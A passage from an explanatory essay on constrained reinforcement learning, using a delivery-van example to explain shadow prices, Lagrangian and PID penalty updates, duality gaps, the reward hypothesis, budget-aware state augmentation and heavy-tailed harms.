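Let P(d) be the highest return available with a harm budget of d. For the van, P(0) is 6, P(1) is 9, P(2) is 9.33 and P(4) is 10. Between budgets of 1 and 4, each extra point of permitted harm raises the highest return by 1/3 of a euro, which is also the price that solves the dual problem at d = 2.

The two numbers match for a simple reason. Suppose that at the price λ\*, the best policy for budget d uses the whole budget and has the highest penalised return of any policy, P(d) − λ\*d. Now loosen the budget by one unit. The best policy for the new budget earns P(d + 1) and does at most d + 1 units of harm, so its penalised return is at least P(d + 1) − λ\*(d + 1). That can't be higher than P(d) − λ\*d, which was already the highest. Rearranging gives

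P(d + 1) − P(d) ≤ λ\*

so one more unit of budget earns at most λ\*. The same argument with one unit less shows that tightening the budget loses at least λ\*. For small changes the gain and the loss are usually equal, and the price is then exactly the reward gained per extra unit of budget. This is the shadow price in the optimisation sense.

At a few budgets, the gain per point from a slightly larger budget differs from the loss per point from a slightly smaller one. With d = 1, the gain is a third of a euro and the loss is €3, and any price in between produces medium driving. With d = 5, even fast driving fits within the budget, so extra budget is worth nothing and the price falls to zero.

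The shadow price depends on both the budget and what the company earns. If delivery fees doubled, the shadow price would double to 2/3, and the training loop would reach the new value automatically. These vans would keep the same mix, unlike vans with a fixed penalty.

### When the dual problem gives the exact answer

The lowest ceiling doesn't always equal the best return. In the earlier example with a budget of 0.6 and no mixing of styles, the company's best option is careful driving, which earns €7, while the lowest ceiling is €7.80. The 80-cent difference is a duality gap. When there is a gap, even the best price leads to the wrong policy.

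Researchers had reason to worry about such gaps, because reinforcement learning problems are not convex, and the usual guarantees of a zero gap apply to convex problems. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is nevertheless zero under two conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and at least one policy must satisfy every limit with room to spare. (Optimisation textbooks call this second requirement Slater's condition.)

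The proof works by averaging the visit frequencies of policies, meaning how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies and any weights, a third policy exists whose visit frequencies are the weighted average of theirs, so its reward and cost are the same weighted averages of their rewards and costs. P(d) is therefore concave, which means its graph never falls below a straight line between two of its points, and a known theorem then implies that the gap is zero. The result applies to the full set of policies, including those that choose actions at random, so it doesn't help a company that has to certify one fixed driving style.

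The second condition fails when no policy can meet the budget. The price then keeps rising, as with the vehicle already sliding towards a wall. Designers often put a ceiling on the price to prevent this. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the ceiling at the highest tested price up to which the average return stays above 75% of its unpenalised level. The ceiling was 1 in one of five simulated environments, 10 in two others and 30 in the remaining two, so a ceiling chosen for one task can be far too high or too low for another.

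#### What neural networks lose

A neural network can't represent every possible policy. Let ε be the largest error in its action probabilities, added up over all actions, in whichever situation it fits worst. Paternain and colleagues prove that the dual problem's answer then falls short of the true best return by at most

(B₀ + λB) × ε/(1 − γ)

where B₀ is the largest possible reward per step, B is the largest possible reward or cost per step, and λ is the shadow price of a slightly tighter budget. (With several limits, λ is the sum of their shadow prices.) Suppose rewards and costs never exceed 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01. At a shadow price of 1/3 the loss is at most 1.33, out of a highest possible return of 100. At a shadow price of 50 it could be 51. The guarantee is therefore weakest for tight budgets, where the shadow price is high.

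Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use don't come close to representing every way of choosing actions at random. These networks typically output an average action and sometimes a spread around it. If a van's network chose speeds from a bell curve centred between medium and fast, the van would mostly drive at speeds between the two, which isn't the same as driving fast one time in three.

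The theory also assumes that the learning algorithm comes close to the best policy at every price. Paternain and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small grid with a short route over an unsafe bridge and a longer one over a safe bridge. The agent had to stay off the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the best route exactly at each price, the gap nearly vanished. When they replaced this with a single learning step, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still ended up on the safe bridge. With a very coarse policy, which treated large blocks of squares as one, the agent couldn't learn a successful route.

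### The right price can leave the policy undecided

A zero gap guarantees the right price, but the company also needs a policy. At a price of 1/3, every mix of medium and fast driving scores the same, so the price alone doesn't determine which mix to use.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no pair of reward weights singles out the solution. A patrol robot moves among three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two outer places, and as much time as possible in the middle one. The solution is to choose at random between the two moves available at each place. The weighted reward gives the robot 1 for each moment in the middle and λ₁ or λ₂ for each moment in one of the outer places. If one of these weights is above 1 and higher than the other, the robot does best to stay in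 the corresponding outer place forever. If both are below 1, it does best to spend half its time in the middle. If both equal 1, all policies earn the same reward.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the training loop still meets every limit on long-run average, with probability one, if it never stops updating the price and always uses the best policy for the current price. With a single limit, the average reward is also within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is now the largest distance between the cost and the budget. For the van, with η = 0.1 and B = 2, the loss could be up to 20 cents per trip, although the cycle above loses nothing.

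One way to use this result is to save every policy from training and pick one at random for each run. This works for the van, which has two policies to save, but for a neural network that changes a little in every round, it means storing thousands of networks.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose training one policy that takes the current price as an input, along with its observations. During training, the algorithm tries many prices. After training, the system keeps updating the price, and the policy responds. In a test with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of a robot's time, all 100 runs met all four requirements. A van built this way would drive fast once, which would raise its price, and then drive at medium speed twice. It would need a running estimate of the harm it causes on real streets, which is much harder to get than in a simulator.

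Experiments by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also show why prices tend to overshoot in practice. In the van example, driving changes as soon as the price crosses 1/3. But when they trained the patrol robot with small, simultaneous updates to policy and price, one price passed the critical value at about round 382,000, and the robot's behaviour didn't switch until about round 390,000. The price kept rising in the meantime, so the robot broke its limits by more before it corrected itself.

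### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Many modern algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict future reward so that the policy can learn before an episode ends. Critics can learn discounted totals, but some limits don't take that form, such as a limit on a motor's average torque or on the probability of a crash.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, uses two versions of the cost. The critic and the policy train on the discounted penalised reward, while the penalty weight is adjusted to meet the designer's original limit. The critic updates fastest, then the policy, then the penalty weight. The paper proves that this process converges to a policy within the limit if every policy that is a local minimum of the discounted cost also meets the original limit. A robot that can always reach zero torque meets this condition. The proof doesn't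 guarantee that the resulting policy is the best one within the limit.

In a first test, a simulated Mars rover had to cross a grid on which the shorter routes passed more rocks. With the crash probability limited to 1% and then to 50%, the method learned faster and more steadily than the same kind of price update without the discounted version of the cost. A second test limited six simulated robots to an average torque of 25%, to make their motors last longer. Each cell gives torque, then reward:

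| Robot | No penalty | Fixed penalty of 0.1 | Learned price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

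With the learned penalty, three of the six robots ended under the limit and the other three slightly over it. The half-cheetah is the strongest case for the method, since a fixed penalty of 0.1 left it with no reward. The method looks worst on the walker, which already met the limit without any penalty. Its correct penalty was therefore about zero, yet it got less than a fifth as much reward with the learned penalty as with none.

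The comparison used fixed penalties of 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The second is 10,000 times the first, and a value between them might have matched the learned penalty on several robots, though finding it would have taken more training runs.

### Damping the price

Control engineers recognise the update λ + η(cost − d) as integral control, which responds to accumulated error and so corrects late. The penalty weight λ rises as long as harm is over the budget d, so it peaks just as harm returns to the budget. Harm then keeps falling, λ slowly follows, and harm climbs past the budget again.

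Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add two terms that engineers have long used to steady thermostats and motors:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest increase)

The excess is the current cost minus the budget. The first term (proportional) rises and falls immediately with the excess. The third term (derivative) responds to rising harm even while the system is within its budget. For example, if the budget is 25 collisions and the count goes from 10 to 22, this term adds 12 × K_D to the price. It ignores decreases, so it never lowers the price. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the plain update again.

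In Safety Gym tests, the plain update led to oscillation or slow, excessive violations in most environments. On a hard task for a four-legged robot with 12 joints, adding the proportional term removed the oscillation at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 while rewards stayed high. On four tasks, the proportional term also reduced the total excess harm over training for every K_I below about 0.1. Raising K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but it lowered the reward, because the price jumped between extremes and left the robot little time to learn the task. The derivative term stopped harm from overshooting the budget and made it approach the budget more slowly.

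Damping can't make the policy settle. With K_P and K_I both at 0.1, the van's price ends up cycling through 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, and the van drives exactly as it did before. The extra terms help when behaviour changes gradually with the price, but the van's changes all at once.

Rescaling the rewards changes the right price, so the three coefficients would have to change too. To avoid this, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost during training so that a price of 1 always gives reward and cost equal influence on the policy update. With this correction, training went almost identically when they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. The price is then no longer measured in reward per unit of harm, so anyone who wants the shadow price has to undo the scaling.

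### Shadow prices for forbidden actions

Some industrial controllers use shadow prices in a different way. In *Reinforcement learning with distance-based incentive/penalty (DIP) updates*, Park, Min and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for a microgrid, a small power network with its own solar panels, generator and battery. Many of the actions it can choose are physically impossible, such as charging the battery faster than it can accept power. When the controller chooses an impossible action, their algorithm finds the nearest possible one, carries it out, and penalises the original choice.

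Earlier methods set the penalty by adding up how far the action broke each rule, so the penalty depends on the units. Exceeding a limit by 2 kilowatts gives a penalty of 2 if the rule is written in kilowatts and 2,000 if it is written in watts. Park and colleagues multiply each violation by the shadow price of its rule, which measures how much closer to the original action the controller could get if that rule were slightly looser. If the controller minimises the squared distance, the shadow price is 4 for the rule in kilowatts and 0.004 for the rule in watts, so the penalty is 8 in both cases.

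Park and colleagues report that their penalty worked better than earlier ones. But these shadow prices come from the search for the nearest possible action, not from the reward. They measure how much a rule restricts one action, not the financial loss or injuries that breaking it would cause. The algorithm still multiplies the total by a weight that the designer has to choose.

### Do learned prices settle down?

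Recent evidence is mixed. The largest comparison is *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues carried out 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. They trained policies at 25 fixed prices between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between reward and harm. Then, at two budgets per task, they compared the plain update, a PID update, and the fixed price that looked best for that budget.

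No method was consistently best. Average harm over ten runs exceeded the budget in four of the 16 cases with the plain update, seven with the PID update and seven with the fixed price. With the plain update, average harm was never more than 11% over budget. With the PID update, it reached 27.5 on one task with a budget of 10. These results may be weak evidence about well-tuned PID control, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, with a K_P of 0.0001 and no derivative term, whereas Stooke and colleagues had used a K_P of 0.25 or 1.

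A method can also meet its budget on average while exceeding it in some runs. On a running task with a budget of 25, the PID update averaged 16.8 with a standard deviation of 28.3, so some runs must have gone well over the budget. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter budget than the one they need. That seems sensible for a single van that will go on to drive real streets.

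Older comparisons give mixed results for Lagrangian methods. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe learning methods, found that they generally did best on safety but struggled to learn tasks with robot arms. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, found no significant difference between PID and plain updates even after considerable tuning, and on one task no Lagrangian method converged.

Researchers are still proposing fixes, which suggests they don't consider the problem solved. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that both plain and PID updates suffer from oscillation and frequent violations. They replace these updates with a method from control engineering that estimates disturbances and cancels them, and report up to 74% fewer violations, though this is their own best-case figure. *How Does the Lagrangian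 Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports better stability than its baselines for policies that build each action by gradually refining random noise. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to stabilise a harder version of the problem, in which a network learns a separate penalty weight for each state.

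### Choosing the budget

Spoor and colleagues point out that designers often pick a budget arbitrarily, without knowing how much it restricts the system. In their tests with the plain update, raising the budget from 10 to 25 increased the average reward from 6.6 to 22.8 on a task where a robot has to reach goals among hazards, but brought no gain on a task where the robot moves in a circle. A designer who tests a method at one budget may therefore learn little about how it works at another, and Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at least two budgets for each task.

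In one of their curves, for a hopping robot, extra budget is valuable up to about 25, worth less from 25 to 300, and valuable again above 300. This is odd because, under the zero-gap theorem, the true curve can only get flatter as the budget grows. Otherwise, a mixture of policies from the two steep parts would beat the policies in the middle. The dip may be noise, or the trained networks may fall short of the theoretical best.

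A budget also gives the system no reason to do better than the budget. Spoor and colleagues repeat an observation by Ray and colleagues that safety requirements typically saturate, so that going beyond the threshold makes a system no safer. That is plausible for a torque limit but not for road deaths. Suppose a new sensor halves the harm of every driving style. With a budget of 2, the van would drive fast on every trip and still do 2 points of harm, so the sensor would make it faster but no safer. With a fixed price of 1, the van would keep driving at medium speed and its harm would fall from 1 point to 0.5. A company that uses a budget has to lower it when safety becomes easier to achieve.

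The main objection to budgets is that they only move the value judgement from the price of harm to the amount allowed. People who can't agree on what an injury is worth in euros may not agree on how many injuries are acceptable either. Every budget also implies a price. By choosing a budget of 2 over a budget of 1, the company accepts one more point of harm per trip in exchange for 33 cents.

The objection is correct, but the judgement is easier to deal with as a limit than as a weight. Paternain and colleagues note that limits are often considerably simpler to specify than weights, whose effect on behaviour is hard to predict. Residents can understand and argue about a requirement such as "no more deaths per kilometre than human drivers cause", and a regulator can compare it with what the vans do. That comparison takes a long time for deaths, because the regulator would need to see about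 300 million kilometres without a death to be 95% confident that a fleet kills fewer than one person per 100 million kilometres. Scrapes and minor injuries are common enough to check much sooner.

The learned price can also help people contest the budget. If the budget limits the expected number of deaths and reward is in dollars, a stable price estimates what the company would lose by preventing one more death. If it settles at $3 million, residents would have a strong case for a tighter budget, because the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14.2 million. If it settles at $60 million, the company could reply that the same money would save more lives if spent on crash barriers.

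## Requirements that no single reward number expresses

With a budget of 2 points of harm per trip, the correct price for the delivery company is 1/3 of a euro per point. At that price, medium driving, fast driving and every mix of the two score the same, so a van that always drives fast earns the highest possible penalised reward while doing twice the harm the budget allows. The company wants fast driving on one trip in three, but no price makes that the only best policy.

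Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that this problem is common. When there is only one reward to maximise, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning it never chooses at random. In many constrained MDPs, however, every deterministic policy is worse than the best randomised one. With the correct penalty weight, the best randomised policy ties with infinitely many others, and an algorithm that maximises the penalised reward may return any of them.

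He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each option a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does, so she could play rock every time. But Bob could then switch to paper. Alice leaves him nothing to exploit only if she plays all three equally. The van's best mix of medium and fast driving is similar, because it is the only mix at which an algorithm that kept adjusting the price would leave the price at 1/3.

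Szepesvári suggests changing the penalty weight quickly and the policy slowly, the reverse of the usual order. In a simulated problem with one state and two actions, the policy then settled on the right mix of actions. When the penalty weight changed more slowly than the policy, the policy kept swinging between extremes. Convergence was slow even in this simple problem, which worried him, and he hadn't seen a complete proof that the approach works.

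A budget also makes the best behaviour in one place depend on what happens in unrelated places. With a single reward, one policy can be best from every starting point, but Szepesvári gives an example in which a constraint makes this impossible. Suppose half of the company's trips are on an industrial estate where no driving style causes harm. Trips in town can then average 4 points, so the best policy is to drive fast on every trip there. If the estate closes, the best policy in town goes back to driving fast one time in three, even though nothing in town has changed.

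A company could rule out random choices for its vans because they are hard to explain to a customer or a court. But even checking whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

### The reward hypothesis

Szepesvári was writing about the reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It is the claim that all our goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. As research advice, to concentrate on problems with one objective, the hypothesis survives the van example. As a claim that one reward function is enough for any problem, it conflicts with CMDPs. (A bolder claim, that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence itself, drew a reply from Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.)

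Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals fit the hypothesis. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where each lottery gives the chances of different histories, and a history records everything the system observes and does. They then state five axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
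- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B still does after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with some third lottery C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same event at the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that event. The factor lies between 0 and 1.

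The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that anyone who satisfies them acts as if maximising the average of some utility. The fifth lets a designer split that utility into a reward for each step. If t is the first event and h is the rest of the history, then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward function and a discount factor of this kind exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

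### How a budget breaks the axioms

Bowling and colleagues point out that constraints can violate independence and continuity. Suppose the delivery company prefers any option within its budget of 2 to any option over budget, and otherwise prefers higher earnings.

| Option | Expected earnings | Expected harm | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| Fast | 10 | 4 | No |
| Coin toss: medium or slow | 7.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
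| Coin toss: fast or slow | 8 | 2 | Yes |

The company's preferences violate the independence axiom. It prefers medium-speed driving to fast driving, but reverses that preference when each is mixed half and half with slow driving, because both mixes are within budget and the one with fast driving earns more.

The company prefers medium driving to slow driving, and slow driving to fast driving. Continuity requires that some gamble between medium and fast driving be exactly as good as slow driving. If the chance of medium driving is at least 2/3, the gamble stays within budget and earns at least €9, which is better than slow driving's €6. If the chance is lower, the gamble exceeds the budget and is worse than slow driving. No gamble is exactly as good as slow driving, so the company's preferences violate continuity.

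### Are these preferences irrational?

Someone who accepts the hypothesis can reply that the company's preferences are incoherent and so don't count as a goal. Bowling and colleagues come close to saying this. They say that CMDPs don't always respect their notion of goals and purposes, and that their theorem presumes people can express their goals rationally.

This reply has some merit. Suppose the company tosses a coin each morning and drives slowly on tails. Before the toss, its best plan is to drive fast on heads, which averages exactly 2 points of harm across both outcomes. Once the coin lands heads, driving fast carries an expected 4 points of harm, so the company now prefers medium driving, even though it had already planned for heads. It can stick to the plan by continuing to count the harm it would have avoided on tails, but people on the road that day still face the expected 4 points.

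However, breaking independence isn't always irrational. Suppose the company has to send all its traffic down one of two similar streets for the next ten years, and neither choice is better. Independence then implies that tossing a coin is no better than picking the first street. People on the first street could reasonably think the coin toss fairer. A defender of the axioms could count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome, so that preferring the coin toss no longer breaks independence. But if anyone may redescribe outcomes in this way, the axiom rules out very little.

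Completeness is also doubtful for some choices, such as the town council's choice between a road and a burial ground. A harm budget may also come from a law or a licence, which the company has to obey whether or not the regulator's preferences are coherent. The axioms are most convincing for one person gambling with their own money, and much less so for the many harm budgets that are limits a community places on the risks a company imposes on it.

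### Ranking every policy correctly

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, distinguish two things a designer might want from a reward. One is for the right policy to score highest. If that policy takes one fixed action in each situation, the designer can easily achieve this by giving 0 for the actions it would take and −1 for all others. But the designer must already know the right policy to do this.

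A stricter test is whether the reward ranks all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate use this test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. They prove that a single reward passes the test only if the goal is a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards and costs.

This proof uses visit frequencies, as the zero-gap proof does. Suppose that a rule ranks policies only by their expected reward J and expected cost Jc, and that a single reward R gives the same ranking.

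1. Two policies with the same J and the same Jc tie under the rule, so they must also have the same expected R.
2. J, Jc and the expected R are all weighted sums of the visit frequencies. Any change in the frequencies that leaves J and Jc the same must therefore leave the expected R the same. (Skalse and Abate show that the available policies cover enough different frequencies for this step to work.)
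3. By linear algebra, the expected R must then be a weighted sum of J and Jc, apart from a constant.

If reward counts in favour and harm counts against, that weighted sum is the penalised return with some penalty weight λ. A budget doesn't fit this form, because λ would have to be below 1/3 to rank the van's best mix above medium driving and above 1/3 to rank medium driving above fast driving. By the same theorem, a single reward can't express judging a policy by its worst result on several rewards, or by how many targets it meets, except in trivial cases such as a target that every policy meets.

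Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward function can reproduce the effect of such a curve step by step if γ is at least 0.5, because any second reward function that ranks all conceivable histories in the same order as the first must give the same totals, apart from a change of scale and an added constant. Likewise, a designer who wants the penalty to grow with the square of the total harm on a trip can't achieve this by adjusting the penalty for each step, because how much the next scrape should add depends on how many came before it.

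Bowling and colleagues describe a small example in which the best choice depends on remembering an earlier reward. A system first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1. If 0 and 1 are equally likely at first and the penalty on variance has a weight above 2, the system does best by choosing the opposite of what it received, which guarantees a total of 1. A policy that can't observe the first reward can't do this.

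Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what must remain possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". The side-effect penalties for gridworlds were attempts to enforce instructions like this. An ordinary reward can rank policies correctly in any one known environment, but no single reward function does so in every environment. A designer would have to work out which states allow a return, and repeat this whenever the environment changed.

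### Ranking harm first

A designer can also avoid putting a euro value on harm by ranking it ahead of earnings. Under this lexicographic ordering, the designer always prefers the policy with less expected harm and uses earnings only to break ties. For the van, harm is measured by how often it enters the burial ground.

A lexicographic ordering that ranks harm first satisfies independence but breaks continuity, because no gain in earnings makes up for any extra harm. No penalised reward reproduces this ordering either. Suppose one van earns €10 and does 4 points of harm, while another delivers nothing and does 3.99 points. The harm-first ordering prefers the second van, but a penalised reward ranks it higher only if λ is above 1,000. If the second van did 3.999 points of harm, λ would have to be above 10,000. Mixing policies can make the difference in harm arbitrarily small, so no finite λ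 is always enough. Massiani and colleagues proved, for failures that a system can always avoid, that a finite penalty can still make the right policy score highest.

Ranking harm first leaves other goals almost no influence on the decision. In the running example, the van drives slowly because slow driving does no harm. But on real streets every trip carries some risk, so the van would stay parked, even if the risk were one scraped bumper in a billion trips.

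A threshold solves this. Skalse and Abate define an ordering that ranks policies by harm if they exceed the harm budget and by earnings if they don't. The best policy is then the same as in the CMDP, but the ordering also ranks the policies that exceed the budget. They cite existing algorithms for both the strict ordering and the version with a threshold, so a designer doesn't have to compress either into one reward. With a threshold, the designer must again choose a budget, but still doesn't have to put a price on harm.

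### Letting the policy see the price

Szepesvári shows that a CMDP can't be turned into an ordinary single-reward problem with the same states and actions. This leaves open a single-reward problem with more states, in which the policy observes something about what has already happened. Bowling and colleagues similarly show that a reward can always express preferences that satisfy the first four axioms, as long as it may depend on the whole history.

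A designer can also let the reward change over time. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that no fixed reward function can express a broad class of problems that includes CMDPs. They turn such problems into a game in which the reward changes in response to the policy, much as a learned penalty weight does.

The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues combines both ideas by letting the policy observe the current penalty weight on harm. This weight is a simple record of past excess harm, and any ordinary reinforcement learning method can train the policy.

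If an operator froze the penalty weight after training, the van would again always drive the same way. The method also guarantees only long-run averages, so one trip can do 4 points of harm as long as others do less.

### Letting the policy see the remaining budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, set a limit for every run instead of for the average. They argue that a price isn't an intuitive sign of how close a system is to breaking its limit, so they let the policy observe the share of the budget that remains. This share, z, starts at 1. After each step with cost c, it becomes

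z − c/d

(The general formula also divides by a discount factor, which is 1 in the paper's tests.) While z is zero or more, the system receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, it receives a penalty of −n at every step instead.

Suppose the van has a budget of 2 points for each trip. A near miss that scores 0.5 takes z from 1 to 0.75, and a scraped mirror that scores 1 then takes it to 0.25. Because it observes z, the van can learn to drive more slowly for the rest of the trip, when a second scrape would take z below zero. A van that couldn't observe z would have to drive the same way whether or not it had already scraped a mirror.

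Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy stays within its budget with probability one and earns as much reward as any other policy that does so. The proof assumes that such a policy exists. If every trip carries some chance of exceeding the budget, all policies score minus infinity and the theorem doesn't apply. In practice the penalty n is finite, and the optimal values approach those of the infinite case as n grows.

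The stricter limit costs the company some money. If each driving style always did exactly its average harm, a limit of 2 on every trip would rule out fast driving, and the van would earn €9 per trip instead of the €9.33 it earns with the best mix. In return, no residents would have the van do 4 points of harm on their street.

Sootla and colleagues trained each method five times and tested each resulting policy on 100 runs. On a task where a robot swings up a pendulum, three standard algorithms with the extra input and the penalty stayed within the budget on every run. Versions of the same algorithms with a learned penalty weight exceeded the budget on some runs. On a double pendulum, methods that limited average harm learned to avoid harm from some starting positions and largely ignore it from others. Average harm met the limit, but the amount of harm varied widely between runs.

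Five hundred clean runs are good evidence, but they don't establish that the probability of staying within the budget is one. Even if the runs were independent, they would only rule out a failure rate above about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Sootla and colleagues use aircraft landings as an example where a 99% success rate may not be enough. On harder tasks from Safety Gym, a few runs exceeded the budget, and average reward was lower than with the method that learns the penalty weight.

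They also tested the two parts of the method separately. Without the penalty, the double pendulum behaved much as if it had no limit. With the penalty but without z as an input, the policy left much of its budget unused and did the task worse, since it had no information about how much more harm the budget allowed. On the simpler pendulum, which always started near the same position, removing z mattered much less.

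Because the budget is the starting value of an input, an operator can change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, though a few runs exceeded the budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept more runs within budget. A company could give its vans a smaller budget near a school without training a new policy.

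The choice of n still matters. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with high harm, but that number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because such large values make training less accurate. The method also doesn't prevent harm during training, and Sootla and colleagues didn't test it with several budgets at once.

### Penalties that start at the budget

In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), Jiang, Mai and colleagues let the policy observe the total harm so far. A run is penalized only if its total harm exceeds a set limit, and the penalty is then λ times all of its harm, not just the excess. With a limit of 2 and λ = 3, a run with 1.9 points of harm receives no penalty, while a run with 2.1 points receives a penalty of 6.3. The formula also cancels the effect of discounting, so harm late in a run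 is penalized as much as harm at the start.

A large enough finite λ provably keeps the chance of exceeding the budget below any level the designer chooses. If, as before, each driving style always does its average harm, the best policy that never exceeds a budget of 2 is medium driving, which earns €9 and incurs no penalty. The optimal policy must therefore score at least 9. No policy earns more than €10 before penalties, so the optimal policy's expected penalty is at most 1. Each trip over the budget incurs a penalty of at least 2λ, so the chance of such a trip is at most 1/(2λ), or 1% when λ = 50.

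A penalty this large is often unnecessary. In this example, any λ above 1/4 gives medium driving the highest score. To calculate the bound, the company would need to know the earnings of both the best unrestricted policy and the best policy that never exceeds the budget, and it usually knows neither figure before training.

A similar theorem for average harm guarantees here that the average stays within the budget if λ is at least 1. But the result is medium driving on every trip, so the company again earns 33 cents less than with the best mix. The bound is also useless if some policy could use exactly the whole budget on every run, because the formula would then divide by zero.

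Jiang and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a robot could take a short route through pits or a longer, safer one. With harm limited to an average of 2, both of their algorithms met the limit after about 1,000 episodes and earned similar rewards. Of the two other methods tested, one earned more but did over twice the permitted harm, and the other learned more slowly and also exceeded the limit. Neither of these used a learned penalty weight λ, so the test doesn't show whether observing past harm works better than adjusting λ.

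Values of 1, 5 and 10 for λ all worked reasonably well on the grid, while 0.001 had almost no effect. In their main algorithms, Jiang and colleagues start with a higher λ and cut it by 5% whenever all recent runs have stayed within the budget, until it reaches a fixed minimum. They acknowledge that the starting value and the minimum may need tuning for each task.

They also give a version whose penalty doesn't depend on the amount of harm. For each λ, its optimal policy is also the best one under some limit on the chance of exceeding the budget. But the designer chooses λ and learns the corresponding limit only after training. This version also penalizes a trip that ends slightly over budget as much as one that kills someone, if both exceed the budget at the same moment. The penalty in Sauté RL has the same weakness, because it is −n at every step however far z has fallen below zero.

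## Harms whose worst cases dominate the average

A penalty on average harm counts a death as worse than a scrape, which a flat penalty for exceeding a budget does not. But the average can be acceptable even when a few trips are terrible, and for some harms it depends mostly on events too rare to occur in training.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a simple example. A policy does no harm in 90 out of 100 episodes and incurs a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but the worst 10% of episodes average 100, four times the budget.

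Learning the penalty weight during training doesn't help, because the algorithm adjusts the weight using only the mean harm. A policy with a harm of exactly 10 in every episode would get the same penalty as one whose harm varies but averages 10. In both cases the mean is 15 below the limit, so the algorithm lowers the weight.

In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) report that 18 of the 175 trained policies they tested met their cost budget on average but exceeded it in the worst 5% of runs. They had added an occasional spike to the cost to make such gaps possible, and they tested each policy only 20 times, so the "worst 5%" was a single run. The results show that such gaps occur, but 18 in 175 isn't an estimate of how often they would occur on real streets.

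### When rare events make up the average

Suppose every crash has a severity of at least 1 (a scraped bumper), and the chance that a crash is worse than x is

P(severity > x) = x^(−a)

This is a Pareto distribution with tail index a. A lower index makes extreme crashes more common. One crash in 1,000 is worse than 100 when a = 1.5, compared with about one in 160 when a = 1.1.

If a is above 1, the average severity is a/(a − 1), and the average over the worst fraction α of crashes is α^(−1/a) times as large. The last column of the table shows how the average changes if the designer counts every crash above 100 as 100.

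| Tail index | Average | Average of the worst 1% | Share of the average due to the worst 1% | Average if clipped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 65 | 22% | 2.8 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 724 | 66% | 4.7 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | undefined | 5.6 |

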